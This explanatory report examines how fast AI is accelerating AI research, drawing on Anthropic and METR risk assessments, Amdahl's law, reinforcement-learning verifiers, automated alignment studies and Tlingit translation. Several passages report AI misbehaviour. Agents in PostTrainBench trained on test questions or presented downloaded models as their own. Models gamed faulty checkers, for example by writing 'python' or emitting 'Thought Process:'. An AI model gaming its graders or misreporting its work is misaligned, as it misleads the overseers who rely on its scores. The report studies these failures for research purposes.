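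Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and added that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

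The roadmap argument is reasonable for technical methods but weaker for a summary number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Markus Brinsa, 2026) focuses on such a number. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement is accurate for 1.97, but most readers would have imagined a lower number.

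The difference matters because a factor of 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Nicholas Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company can meet its threshold for automated research in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe or expect progress at twice the baseline pace, meaning as much in one year as two years would otherwise bring. For this second way, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. The policy distinguishes doubling progress from doubling researchers' productivity, which need not double progress. The second way allows for a case that Wei's example leaves out, in which progress doubles even though AI can't replace the researchers.

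In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the later evidence as showing that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed by November.

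Anthropic announced its own decision on 10 November, in a filing for its stock-market listing. It had determined that it met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had stated in the documentation for Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the documentation covers a single model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research. He also thinks it sensible to count expectations, since faster research shows up in a benchmark trend only after it has happened. But Anthropic doesn't name the future models in the filing, or say how much acceleration it expects from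 them and when, so outsiders can't test the forecast.

McCandlish had promised a report with the company's own analysis within weeks, and the company also promised further reports in its filing. Readers had only the conclusion when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic's incentives are mixed, because rapid progress attracts investors but also regulators, and it triggers obligations under the company's own policy. These incentives don't make the doubling false, and METR reached its estimate independently, but they are good reasons to want the underlying numbers.

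In an essay of 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to "in the near future". According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. The blog is scornful of the rule because Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as exempt safety research. Even so, a waiting period makes sense only if a new model can immediately help build its successor, though it cannot build one alone.

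### How a gradual input can have a sudden effect

All this evidence fits Wei's premise that the ability comes by degrees, but its effect on the speed of research may not. The reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI takes over a share p of the work, which it finishes instantly. People still need 100 × (1 − p) days for the rest, so the project speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − p). If AI does half the work, the project takes 50 days, a speed-up of 2. At 90% it takes 10 days, a speed-up of 10, and at 99% it takes one day, a speed-up of 100. Going from 90% to 99% therefore multiplies the pace by ten, a much larger gain than the doubling from automating the first half.

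In reality, AI also takes time to do its part. If it works s times as fast as people, the speed-up is 1/((1 − p) + p/s). The table compares instant work with work at ten times human speed.

| Share of the work done by AI | Speed-up if AI works instantly | Speed-up if AI works ten times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 |

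Suppose AI does its share of the research instantly, and that share rises from zero by ten percentage points a year. After five years, research would run at twice its old pace. It would reach ten times the old pace after nine years, and 100 times within another eleven months. Those last eleven months would produce roughly 23 years' worth of progress at the old pace, as much as the previous nine years combined. Even with this steady rise in AI's share, an observer would for most of the decade see the modest acceleration that Wei describes, and then have very little time to react.

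The right-hand column fits Wei's view better. If AI works only ten times as fast as people, going from 90% to 99% automation less than doubles the pace. Progress would jump suddenly at the end only if AI automated the last tasks and was extremely fast at everything it had taken over. Computers can write code far faster than people can, but they can't shorten a training run that takes a month on the available chips. Such waiting time counts as part of the job that automation doesn't speed up.

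In Amdahl's law, p is the share of the original job, measured by the time it used to take, that no longer takes anyone's time. Claude leads the 26% in Anthropic's index under human supervision, so that work still takes some human time. Claude also helps with much of the other 74%, and METR's interviews suggest that this assistance accounts for most of the gain. This is why using 26% as p gives a speed-up of at most 1.35, well below the 1.7 that METR's figures imply for AI.

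AI also changes which work gets done. If researchers can get a minor analysis from an agent with almost no effort, they will ask for dozens that they wouldn't have done before. AI's share of the work then rises even if the important results arrive no sooner. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure for this reason. That seems too harsh, since a rise from under 1% to 26% does show that people are delegating more, although it doesn't show how much faster research is moving.

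Amdahl's law can explain the gap between the staff polls and METR's estimate, however. Suppose staff are 12 times as productive at the tasks they have in mind, and those tasks make up 45% of the work that sets the pace of progress. If the other 55% is no faster than before, overall progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.7. The 45% is illustrative and was chosen to fit, but the example shows that enormous gains on particular tasks are compatible with a modest gain for the company. That overall gain would grow quickly if AI began to speed up the remaining work.

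Those who expect a gradual takeoff can reasonably reply that the last tasks may be the slowest to automate. Companies automate the easy tasks first, so what remains is likely to be work such as choosing which problem is worth a month of computing time, or recognising that a promising result is an error. There are few clear scores on which to train a model for that kind of work. The share done by AI might therefore rise quickly to 80% and slowly after that. If the part left to people halves every two years, the speed-up doubles every two years, and it takes nearly seven years to become tenfold and over thirteen to become hundredfold. If each halving takes longer than the one before, the speed-up grows even more slowly.

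This makes simple extrapolation risky. Mowshowitz quotes a more recent calculation by Todd, who extended Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near full automation plausible by the end of that year. A straight line through the two published percentages would reach 100% in early 2028. Both results assume that the last tenth of the work will be as easy to automate as the first quarter was, and six months of data on the easier work can't confirm that.

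The reply also has a weakness, because the list of tasks is not fixed. If code takes almost no effort to produce but judgement about experiments is scarce, a company with enough chips can run more experiments and put less thought into each. *My picture of the present in AI* already describes researchers moving towards work that benefits more from AI. A company can therefore avoid some of the last tasks without automating them. How far it could go depends on how much of good research needs the judgement that models lack, and on how many experiments the company can afford.

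## Why some abilities are easier to improve than others

Developers now improve a model's reasoning mostly through reinforcement learning, which needs some way to tell a good answer from a bad one. Judgement about experiments is hard to train because few clear scores exist for it. This also largely explains Wei's second premise, that some abilities resist improvement much more than others.

### One round of reinforcement learning

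To make a model better at competition mathematics, a developer first needs a verifier, which is any procedure that scores an answer. In this case, a short program with an answer key is enough. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, describes a common way of using a verifier to improve a model.

The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, say eight. The attempts differ because the model picks each word partly at random. The verifier gives each attempt a score r, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A training program then works out how far each score lies from the group's average:

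advantage = (r − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program adjusts the model's weights to make the two correct attempts more likely and the other six less likely. It then repeats this with other problems, many thousands of times.

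When all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem half the time will have both successes and failures among its eight attempts more than 99% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a model that solves it once in a thousand tries. So even a perfect verifier is little help on a task far beyond the model's current ability. Huang makes a similar point about early language models, which needed enough knowledge from pretraining to get some answers right before reinforcement learning could work.

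Slow scoring makes the method impractical. A training run might need a million scored attempts. If each check takes a second and a thousand run at once, checking them all takes about 17 minutes. If an expert needs an hour for each, it takes about 500 years of full-time work and costs $100 million at $100 an hour.

Training can tolerate some scoring errors, provided they are random. A verifier can accept wrong answers (false positives) or reject right ones (false negatives). Gupta and Joshi show that random errors multiply the strength of the training signal by J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 0.7. If J is zero, the scores carry no information about correctness, and if it is negative, training makes the model worse. In one experiment they review, researchers reversed the scores on 40% of the questions. The score of a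 small model, Qwen2.5-7B, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% when the training scores were accurate. Another small model collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30%.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also showed that developers who know the error rates can correct for them. Subtracting the false-positive rate from each score and dividing the result by J gives a score that is right on average.

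Errors that follow a pattern are much more dangerous, because the model can learn the pattern. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the checker for some arithmetic tasks wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model learned to use the word instead of doing the arithmetic, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When the same kind of flaw worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

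Without any verifier, developers have to go back to collecting examples for the model to imitate.

### Verifier's law

Wei generalises all this in his verifier's law, which makes the ease of training AI on a task "proportional to how verifiable the task is". Wei gives five criteria for an easily verified task:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to check: checking a solution takes seconds.
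3. Checkable in bulk: many solutions can go through at the same time.
4. Low noise: the score closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: the score can rank many solutions to one problem, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

The table applies them to four tasks based on Wei's examples.

| Criterion | Program with unit tests | Competition problem with an answer key | Essay | Claim that a new diet improves health |
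|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes, as far as the tests cover the program's purpose | Yes | No, since good readers disagree | Yes |
| Fast to check | Usually seconds | Under a second | Minutes for a person, seconds for a model | Years |
| Checkable in bulk | Yes | Yes | Only with a model as judge | Hardly, since each claim needs its own participants |
| Low noise | Fairly, though tests miss some faults | Yes for the answer, less so for the reasoning | No | Only in a large trial |
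| Continuous reward | Yes, the share of tests passed | No, but an average over many attempts can stand in | Roughly, since readers can rank essays | Yes, the size of the effect |

The essay and the diet are hard to check for different reasons. More time would not make readers agree about the essay. The diet either works or doesn't, but finding out takes years. Wei's second premise overlaps with his third in cases like this, where the domain is hard because the experiment is slow.

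"Proportional" is a figure of speech, since nobody has a unit for how verifiable a task is. The mechanism of reinforcement learning is a better reason to believe the law than Wei's evidence, which is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that most of them are easy to verify. As he notes, it is hard for a benchmark to become popular if it fails any of the first four criteria. The record therefore contains few hard-to-verify tasks, and it would look much the same if AI were making equal progress on those.

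### Automated researchers at the easy end

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is the closest test so far of the easy end of Wei's ordering, which begins with poor style and basic hallucinations. In the study, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 retrained small open models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time. These included deception, hallucination, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

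Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, wrote a short paper describing a new method, and trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program then tested the model. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor rejected any method that copied answers from a stronger model.

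On each of three to five benchmarks, Chen and colleagues measured what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. For example, with two benchmarks, a method that closed 40% of the gap on one and 10% on the other would score 20%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero. The researchers also threw out methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

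For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents did not know about. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In two comparisons on sycophancy, however, the full set-up closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

The study also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not improve it after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues decline to treat this as a direct comparison. The costs are more informative, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher. When a test takes half an hour, spending money on many mediocre ideas can be more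 useful than spending it on a few good ones.

Another experiment resembles Wei's picture of GPT-5 training GPT-6. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that brought the model to 65% on a behavioural audit of the ten faults. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 did a useful part of a successor's training, but less of it than the two scores suggest, because the early version had already received some relevant training and the audit covers only these ten faults.

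This evidence supports Wei's claim about abilities that are easy to improve, but the team chose faults that already had benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Automated researchers could make systematic errors on these tasks that neither people nor other agents notice, and people would then trust a model they should not. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work. They add that some failures may appear only over days of independent activity, so each trial would take far longer than half an hour.

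*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) sets agents a broader task. Each agent got a small model that had only been pretrained and had ten hours on one chip to raise the model's score on a chosen benchmark. The agents were given internet access but no starter code or training data. Across four models and seven benchmarks, the best agent reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the models before post-training and 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' developers. A later conference version of the paper reports 27.9% for the best agent.

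The gap has since narrowed. On Qwen3-4B, one of the four models, *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, reports 36.5% for an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, against 44.8% for the official version. The agent closed 79% of the gap between the untrained and official versions, while the best agent in March closed 36% across all four models. Part of the improvement may come from the choice of model, since the November figures cover only Qwen3-4B.

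The averages hide large differences between tasks. In *TrainExplorer*, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent beat the official model 93.5% to 84% at function calling, which means writing correctly formatted commands for other software. It lost 13.6% to 49.2% at creative writing. Both results fit verifier's law, because a function call has an exact answer, unlike a story.

Competition mathematics fits less well. Its answers are exact too, but in March the best agent raised the average score on AIME, a difficult American school competition, only from 1.7% to 5.0%. A likely reason is that models this small almost never solve such problems, so training has few successes to reinforce. This kind of training needs checkable answers, but it also depends on how close the model already is to solving the problems.

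The comparison with official versions favors the agents in one respect, because each agent trained a model for a single benchmark, while the companies trained theirs for general use. Rank and colleagues also caught some agents cheating by training on the test questions, or by downloading a finished model and presenting it as their own.

### Does hallucination belong with the easy problems?

Two of the ten faults in the August study concern hallucination. In one, a model makes claims that a supplied document does not support, and in the other, it answers confidently when it doesn't know. The agents reduced both, so the persistence of hallucination in deployed models needs an explanation.

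*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to how developers train and grade their models. Some false statements arise in pretraining because a model has no way to distinguish them from facts. They survive later training because most benchmarks reward guessing. If a correct answer scores one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average. If a wrong answer instead lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right.

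*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and general knowledge that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. It also notes that people who choose between answers often prefer the confident one, so a model trained on their preferences learns to sound sure.

The problem remained in November 2026. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models expressed doubt in only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40%, so hedging carried some information, but not enough for a user to rely on. When a question left out something essential, models pointed out the gap or stated their assumptions in only 5.7% of the answers they attempted.

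Hallucination therefore covers several problems of different difficulty. Checking a summary against the original document is fairly easy. Checking every claim in an essay against the world can take longer than writing the essay, as Wei observes in his piece on verification. Training a model to admit ignorance seems easy, but it may lower the model's scores on popular benchmarks. Wei wrote only of "basic" hallucinations, and he was probably right about errors in summaries. The failure to admit ignorance shows that an easy improvement can also be delayed for years because developers are optimising for something else.

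### Mathematics and code

Mathematics, which Wei placed in the middle of his ordering, has moved much faster than his post would lead one to expect. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's September 2026 article *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%.)

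The first score is based on the original 50 problems, and the second on the 43 in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected version that Epoch published in June 2026. The update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors in an answer key can make correct answers count as wrong, so the early score may have been too low, but not by much. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a 5% score would mean success on less than 9% of the rest.

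Tier 4 also covers only a narrow part of mathematics, since a mathematician has chosen each question and knows that it has a definite answer. Progress on that part was very far from "extremely gradual". Surprisingly, mathematics also improved before basic hallucinations did, the reverse of the order in Wei's post. His verifier's law predicts the actual order better than the post does, since an answer key is a much better verifier than anything available for open-ended factual claims.

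Coding has improved greatly too, but its scores are less trustworthy. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test, gives a model real bugs to fix in open-source software and runs tests on the result. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker searched for fixes that were known to be wrong but still passed, and found one for 28.5% of the problems sampled.

The tests also reject some correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found this flaw in the tests for at least 59.4% of them, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Leading models had also seen some of the problems during training. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, conceded in September 2026 that benchmarks built from public software bugs "have real limitations" when it released a cleaned-up version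 of its own benchmark.

Mathematics has stricter verifiers in proof checkers such as Lean, which check every step of a formal proof. Lean can certify that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. An audit of five formal proof benchmarks found thousands of possible defects, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

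### Models that set their own problems

The supply of problems with answer keys or test suites is limited because people have to write them. In self-play, a model generates the problems as well as solving them. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a system called R-Zero, which starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger and a Solver. The Challenger generates problems at the edge of the Solver's ability, and the Solver trains on them. As the Solver improves, the Challenger has to generate harder ones. The method needs no human-written problems, and according to the survey, it works remarkably well where a program can check the answers, as in theorem proving.

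Self-play tends to stall in practice. If it could continue indefinitely, any domain with a good verifier could improve as fast as the available chips allowed. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) attributes the stalling to the usual reward for the problem-setter, which depends only on how often the solver succeeds. The setter learns to produce needlessly complicated problems that are of the right difficulty but teach the solver nothing. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), new problems can also look different while exercising the same few reasoning skills. A program that compares wording would then rate the training data as varied, but the solver stops improving.

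The other danger is that the two models drift away from the truth together. Without an outside check, the system may treat the solver's most common answer as correct, so training rewards agreement. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) separates two safeguards, a filter that decides which problems enter the training set and the accuracy of the reward for those problems. A strict filter kept training stable under every reward the researchers tried, even one based only on the solver's agreement with itself. Without the filter, none of these rewards kept training stable. In one case, giving the problem-setter access to the true answers made training collapse sooner, because the tidy problems it chose helped the solver settle on consistent wrong answers.

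*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues more generally that a closed loop cannot add information on its own. A system can still improve greatly within this limit. AlphaZero's games added no information in this strict sense, because the rules of Go already determine which moves are best, yet the program became far stronger. It could improve because the rules gave it a reliable way to determine who had won. Proof checkers and running code provide similar feedback in mathematics and programming, but a model grading its own essays has no equivalent check.

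### Verifiers made to order

People who expect rapid progress may object that a domain's verifiability can change, and Wei mostly concedes this. Checking a solution to a competition problem can be laborious until somebody writes an answer key, and then it takes a moment. If AI companies can build verifiers for law, medicine and accounting, the hard domains might become easy quite quickly.

Companies already do this for software on a very large scale. Huang describes a developer that began with 102 million proposed changes to public code. It kept those that the projects had accepted and that also changed the tests. An AI agent then rebuilt the software around each one so that another model could practise on it. The result is a reinforcement learning environment, where a model can act and receive a score.

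Most trades have no public archive of finished work with tests attached. For these, AI companies can buy training environments from data firms, which pay people in the trade to write tasks and marking schemes. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* is a test rather than a training environment, but it needs similar materials. It has 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files of client records and detailed marking criteria.

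The marking scheme is usually a rubric, a list of specific requirements for a good answer. For a tax return, one item might be whether the agent noticed a deduction that the client had overlooked. A language model decides whether the answer meets each item, and the score is the share of items met. This helps with Wei's first criterion, since people who disagree about overall quality may agree on the items, and it provides a continuous reward. But the model being trained learns to satisfy the rubric, so it isn't trained on anything the rubric omits.

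Model judges also make more mistakes than simple checkers. On one set of mathematics problems in Gupta and Joshi's review, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. By the formula for J, the rule-based checker passes on about 90% of the training signal and the model judge about 50%. Using several judges helps less than hoped because they tend to make the same errors. Nine leading models together were equivalent to about two independent votes.

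Worse, many of these errors follow patterns. Llama-3-70B accepted a lone punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase as a correct answer 80.6% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 did so 6% of the time. In one training run with a vulnerable judge, 94% of the model's outputs shrank to the words "Thought Process:". Scale Labs reports a subtler version with rubrics, in which the judge's scores keep rising while the true quality of the answers falls. It also offers a simple remedy, but it sells training data, so the remedy would need independent confirmation.

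Results outside mathematics and code are modest so far. On Surge AI's tax test, the best model met at least 95% of the rubric in 10.8% of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, did so in 4.8%. An agent could do most of a tax return correctly and still miss this threshold, and Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that models need more professional data. Even so, GPT-6 Astra is excellent at expert mathematics and unreliable at tax work, which is what verifier's law predicts for a field where verifiers are new and expensive.

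Developers can buy verifiers for a difficult domain, which is expensive but can be faster than solving the problem through research. The pace of improvement then depends on how quickly experts can write tasks, unless models can take over that job. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes an early attempt, a system that generates practice tasks in post-training so that agents can get better at training other models. But quality remains a problem. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model wrote replacement tests for faulty coding problems, and 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the correct fix.

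A verifier can also become obsolete as the model it trains improves. Gupta and Joshi cite one that judged answers without a reference solution and caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are more convincing. A marking scheme that includes the correct answer should be more reliable, but somebody has to know that answer, which is harder once models surpass the experts who write the schemes. Formal mathematics largely avoids this problem because a proof checker can confirm a proof that no person has found.

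## Low-resource languages as the hard case

Wei uses Tlingit, the language of the Tlingit people of southeast Alaska and neighbouring parts of Canada, as an example of an ability that improves only as people collect more data. There is no tool for Tlingit like the proof checker in mathematics.

### Speakers and recordings

Wei's count of about 500 Tlingit speakers matches an old estimate from the Alaska Native Language Center. *Does AI have a place in Tlingit language revitalization?*, a Juneau Empire article written soon after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, reports that estimate. It also quotes X̱ʼunei Lance Twitchell, a professor of Alaska Native languages, who put the number of active speakers closer to 200.

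More recent counts are much lower. The Alaska Native Language Preservation & Advisory Council's *Languages*, a state page revised in January 2024, lists 10 highly proficient and 30 proficient first-language speakers of Tlingit. It also lists about 20 to 25 proficient second-language speakers and 100 learners at lower levels. In KTOO's *Alaska Native languages at crucial juncture, biennial report says* (2024), Twitchell counted seven people who can "do everything" in the language and another 20 who are highly fluent. *Language Program*, an undated page from the Native-owned corporation Sealaska, lists 63 birth speakers, all over 70. In May 2026, The Alaska Current reported 10 fluent speakers.

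These counts differ largely because people disagree about who is a speaker. The Alaska Native Language Preservation & Advisory Council points out that someone who speaks well may modestly answer "no" on a survey, while someone who knows a couple of hundred words answers "yes". On any of the recent counts, at most a few dozen people could reliably correct a machine's Tlingit, and most of them are old.

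There are more recordings than one might expect, but few are readily usable for training a model. Between 2007 and 2013, a project at the University of Alaska Southeast filmed 48.5 hours of Tlingit conversation among 60 elders. It took an hour to translate five minutes of this into English, or to transcribe one minute in Tlingit. At those rates, the whole collection would take about 580 hours to translate and 2,900 to transcribe, which together is nearly two years of full-time work for one person. An elder had to be present for the translation because nearly all the transcribers were second-language learners.

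More material has yet to get the same treatment. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *About Our Collections* describes an archive of over 5,000 recordings, though these cover all of Alaska's Native languages. *Sealaska Corporation*, a grant notice from the US Institute of Museum and Library Services, describes a project to transcribe and translate 24 more hours of oratory by Tlingit, Haida and Tsimshian elders.

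Less material is available to download. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 24.0* (2025) has 10.17 hours of Tlingit, read aloud by three people, and a list of 7,873 sentences. Even at ten words a sentence, that list would be no longer than a novel, whereas language models learn English from trillions of words and word fragments.

### Why a model cannot simply practise

A model that runs out of mathematics problems can invent more and check its answers. It can also invent Tlingit sentences, but no program can check whether they are right. A grammar checker, if somebody wrote one, would catch a badly formed verb but not a well-formed sentence that no Tlingit speaker would say.

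The usual automatic test of a translation measures how many letters or words it shares with a human reference. This requires a reference for every sentence, and it penalises good translations that are worded differently. In a study of Kalamang, a small language of eastern Indonesia, a model lost points for using "He/She" to translate a pronoun that does not mark gender, although that translation is defensible.

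Another language model is no better as a judge unless it already knows Tlingit. When the Juneau Empire asked ChatGPT for a story in Lingít, Twitchell read the result with his class and called it "total nonsense". It was mostly random words strung together, and he thought one of them might not be a word at all. The test is nearly four years old, so it is weak evidence about current models. But the story must have looked like Tlingit to the newspaper and to anyone else who didn't speak it, and a model judge that didn't know the language would have the same trouble recognizing it as nonsense.

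Recognising Tlingit is far easier than judging the quality of Tlingit text. *Visibility as Survival* (2025) reports nearly perfect accuracy at identifying Alaska Native languages when a model sees 40 examples of each. Such a system would be poor at verifying a model's Tlingit output, since it would presumably still classify a jumble of real Tlingit words as Tlingit.

### Learning Kalamang from one book

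The benchmark Machine Translation from One Book tests whether a model can learn to translate a language without large amounts of text. It uses Kalamang because the language has almost no presence on the web, so a model is unlikely to have learned it in pretraining. *Cartridges* (2025) lists the materials: a comprehensive grammar of Kalamang, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of sentences in Kalamang and English. The model reads as much of this as fits into its prompt and then translates new sentences.

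Tanzer and colleagues, who published the benchmark in 2024, also had a person learn Kalamang from the same materials. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how much its letter sequences overlapped with those of a reference translation. The best model scored 45.8 translating into Kalamang and 44.7 translating into English, while the person scored 57.0 and 51.6. The gap in quality is probably wider than the gap in scores, because even a wrong translation earns some points for common letter sequences.

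It seemed at first that the model had read a grammar and applied it, much as a linguist would. *Back to School* (2024) added the materials one at a time, with these results on an automatic translation score:

| Materials in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Word list | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| Word list and sentence pairs | 13.2 | 4.4 |
| Word list, sentence pairs and grammar book | 12.2 | 13.9 |

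The grammar book tripled the score for translation into English but slightly lowered the score for translation into Kalamang, where knowing the rules matters most. The book also contains many translated examples, so its explanations may have contributed little even to the improvement in translation into English.

*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) tested this by separating the book's examples from the rest of its text, and concluded that most of the benefit came from the examples. In one case, the examples alone led to correct grammar, while the explanations did not help. Other cases were mixed. With only the explanations, a model correctly translated "one hundred" but missed another word. With only the examples, it translated most of "coconut leaves" but missed "one hundred". The paper could not assess the quality of translations into Kalamang beyond the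 automatic scores, because none of its authors speaks the language.

This matters for Wei's argument because rules are the most compact information in the book. A linguist who reads that a suffix marks the plural can apply it to every noun in the word list. A model that depends on examples needs to see the suffix many times, and a small language may not have enough examples.

### Speech and translation since 2025

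Speech recognition for small languages has improved a great deal. In November 2025 Meta released a system, described in *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), that transcribes more than 1,600 languages. Tlingit is one of them, listed with a mark that appears to mean "low resource". Meta reports a character error rate below 10% for 78% of the languages. According to The Decoder, the share is 95% among languages with at least ten hours of training audio.

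Tlingit now has just over ten hours of open recordings, so usable transcription may be close. But the three people on those recordings were reading prepared sentences, which is much easier to transcribe than elders talking over one another. A few wrong characters can also seriously distort the meaning, since *shá* means "head" and *sháa* means "woman".

Producing speech is further behind. *OmniVoice* (2026), a text-to-speech system, lists 0.41 for Tlingit in its language table, apparently in hours of recorded speech, which would be about 25 minutes. Turkish has 125, and many little-known languages have nine or ten.

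Translation shows a similar gap. *Omnilingual MT* (Costa-jussà, 2026) presents a system for more than 1,600 languages and tests it partly on sentences that people wrote for the purpose. General-purpose models could often understand poorly supported languages but frequently failed to write them with any accuracy. Specialised models with one to eight billion weights matched or beat a general model with 70 billion, and they could write coherently in many more languages. Better use of the data evidently helped, since the specialised models were much smaller.

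Juneau Empire's *New Sealaska partnership looks to develop AI-powered Tlingit language translator* (2026) reports that the developer David Aragon was working on a Tlingit translator with Sealaska Heritage Institute and looking for volunteers to test it. The article gives only Aragon's own account and no scores, so it is evidence of effort but not yet of success.

### How a model might still improve itself

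A model can practise a language without a judge by translating there and back. It translates an English sentence into Tlingit, translates the result back into English, and scores itself on how well the two English sentences match. It can then use its understanding of Tlingit, which is better than its writing, to check what it writes. However, the score measures only whether its translations in the two directions are consistent. If the model invents a word for "salmon" and uses it consistently, every round trip will succeed, even though Tlingit speakers won't understand the word.

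The exercise is much more useful when it starts from real Tlingit. A model that translates an elder's sentence into English and then tries to recover the original has to match what a speaker said. The model can therefore learn from untranslated transcripts without further help. It still cannot learn the meaning of a word that appears only once, in an uninformative sentence.

A developer could also generate text from a grammar. With 200 nouns and 50 verbs, a program that puts a noun on either side of each verb can write two million sentences, all correct if the rules are. A model seems to need examples rather than explanations, and these sentences would provide them. But they would add no facts about the language beyond those in the rules and the word list, and most would be sentences nobody has had reason to say.

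In a related approach, *SIEVE* (2026) breaks the Kalamang book into groups of words, single grammar rules and example sentences, as material for training a model's weights. WHYY's *How some endangered language speakers get creative with AI for preservation efforts* describes a translator built by Jared Coleman, a computer scientist and member of the Big Pine Paiute Tribe, that combines a language model with hand-written rules. The language model processes the English, which it handles well, and the rules build the Paiute sentence. This keeps the model from making up grammar, but the translator can produce only sentences that its rules cover.

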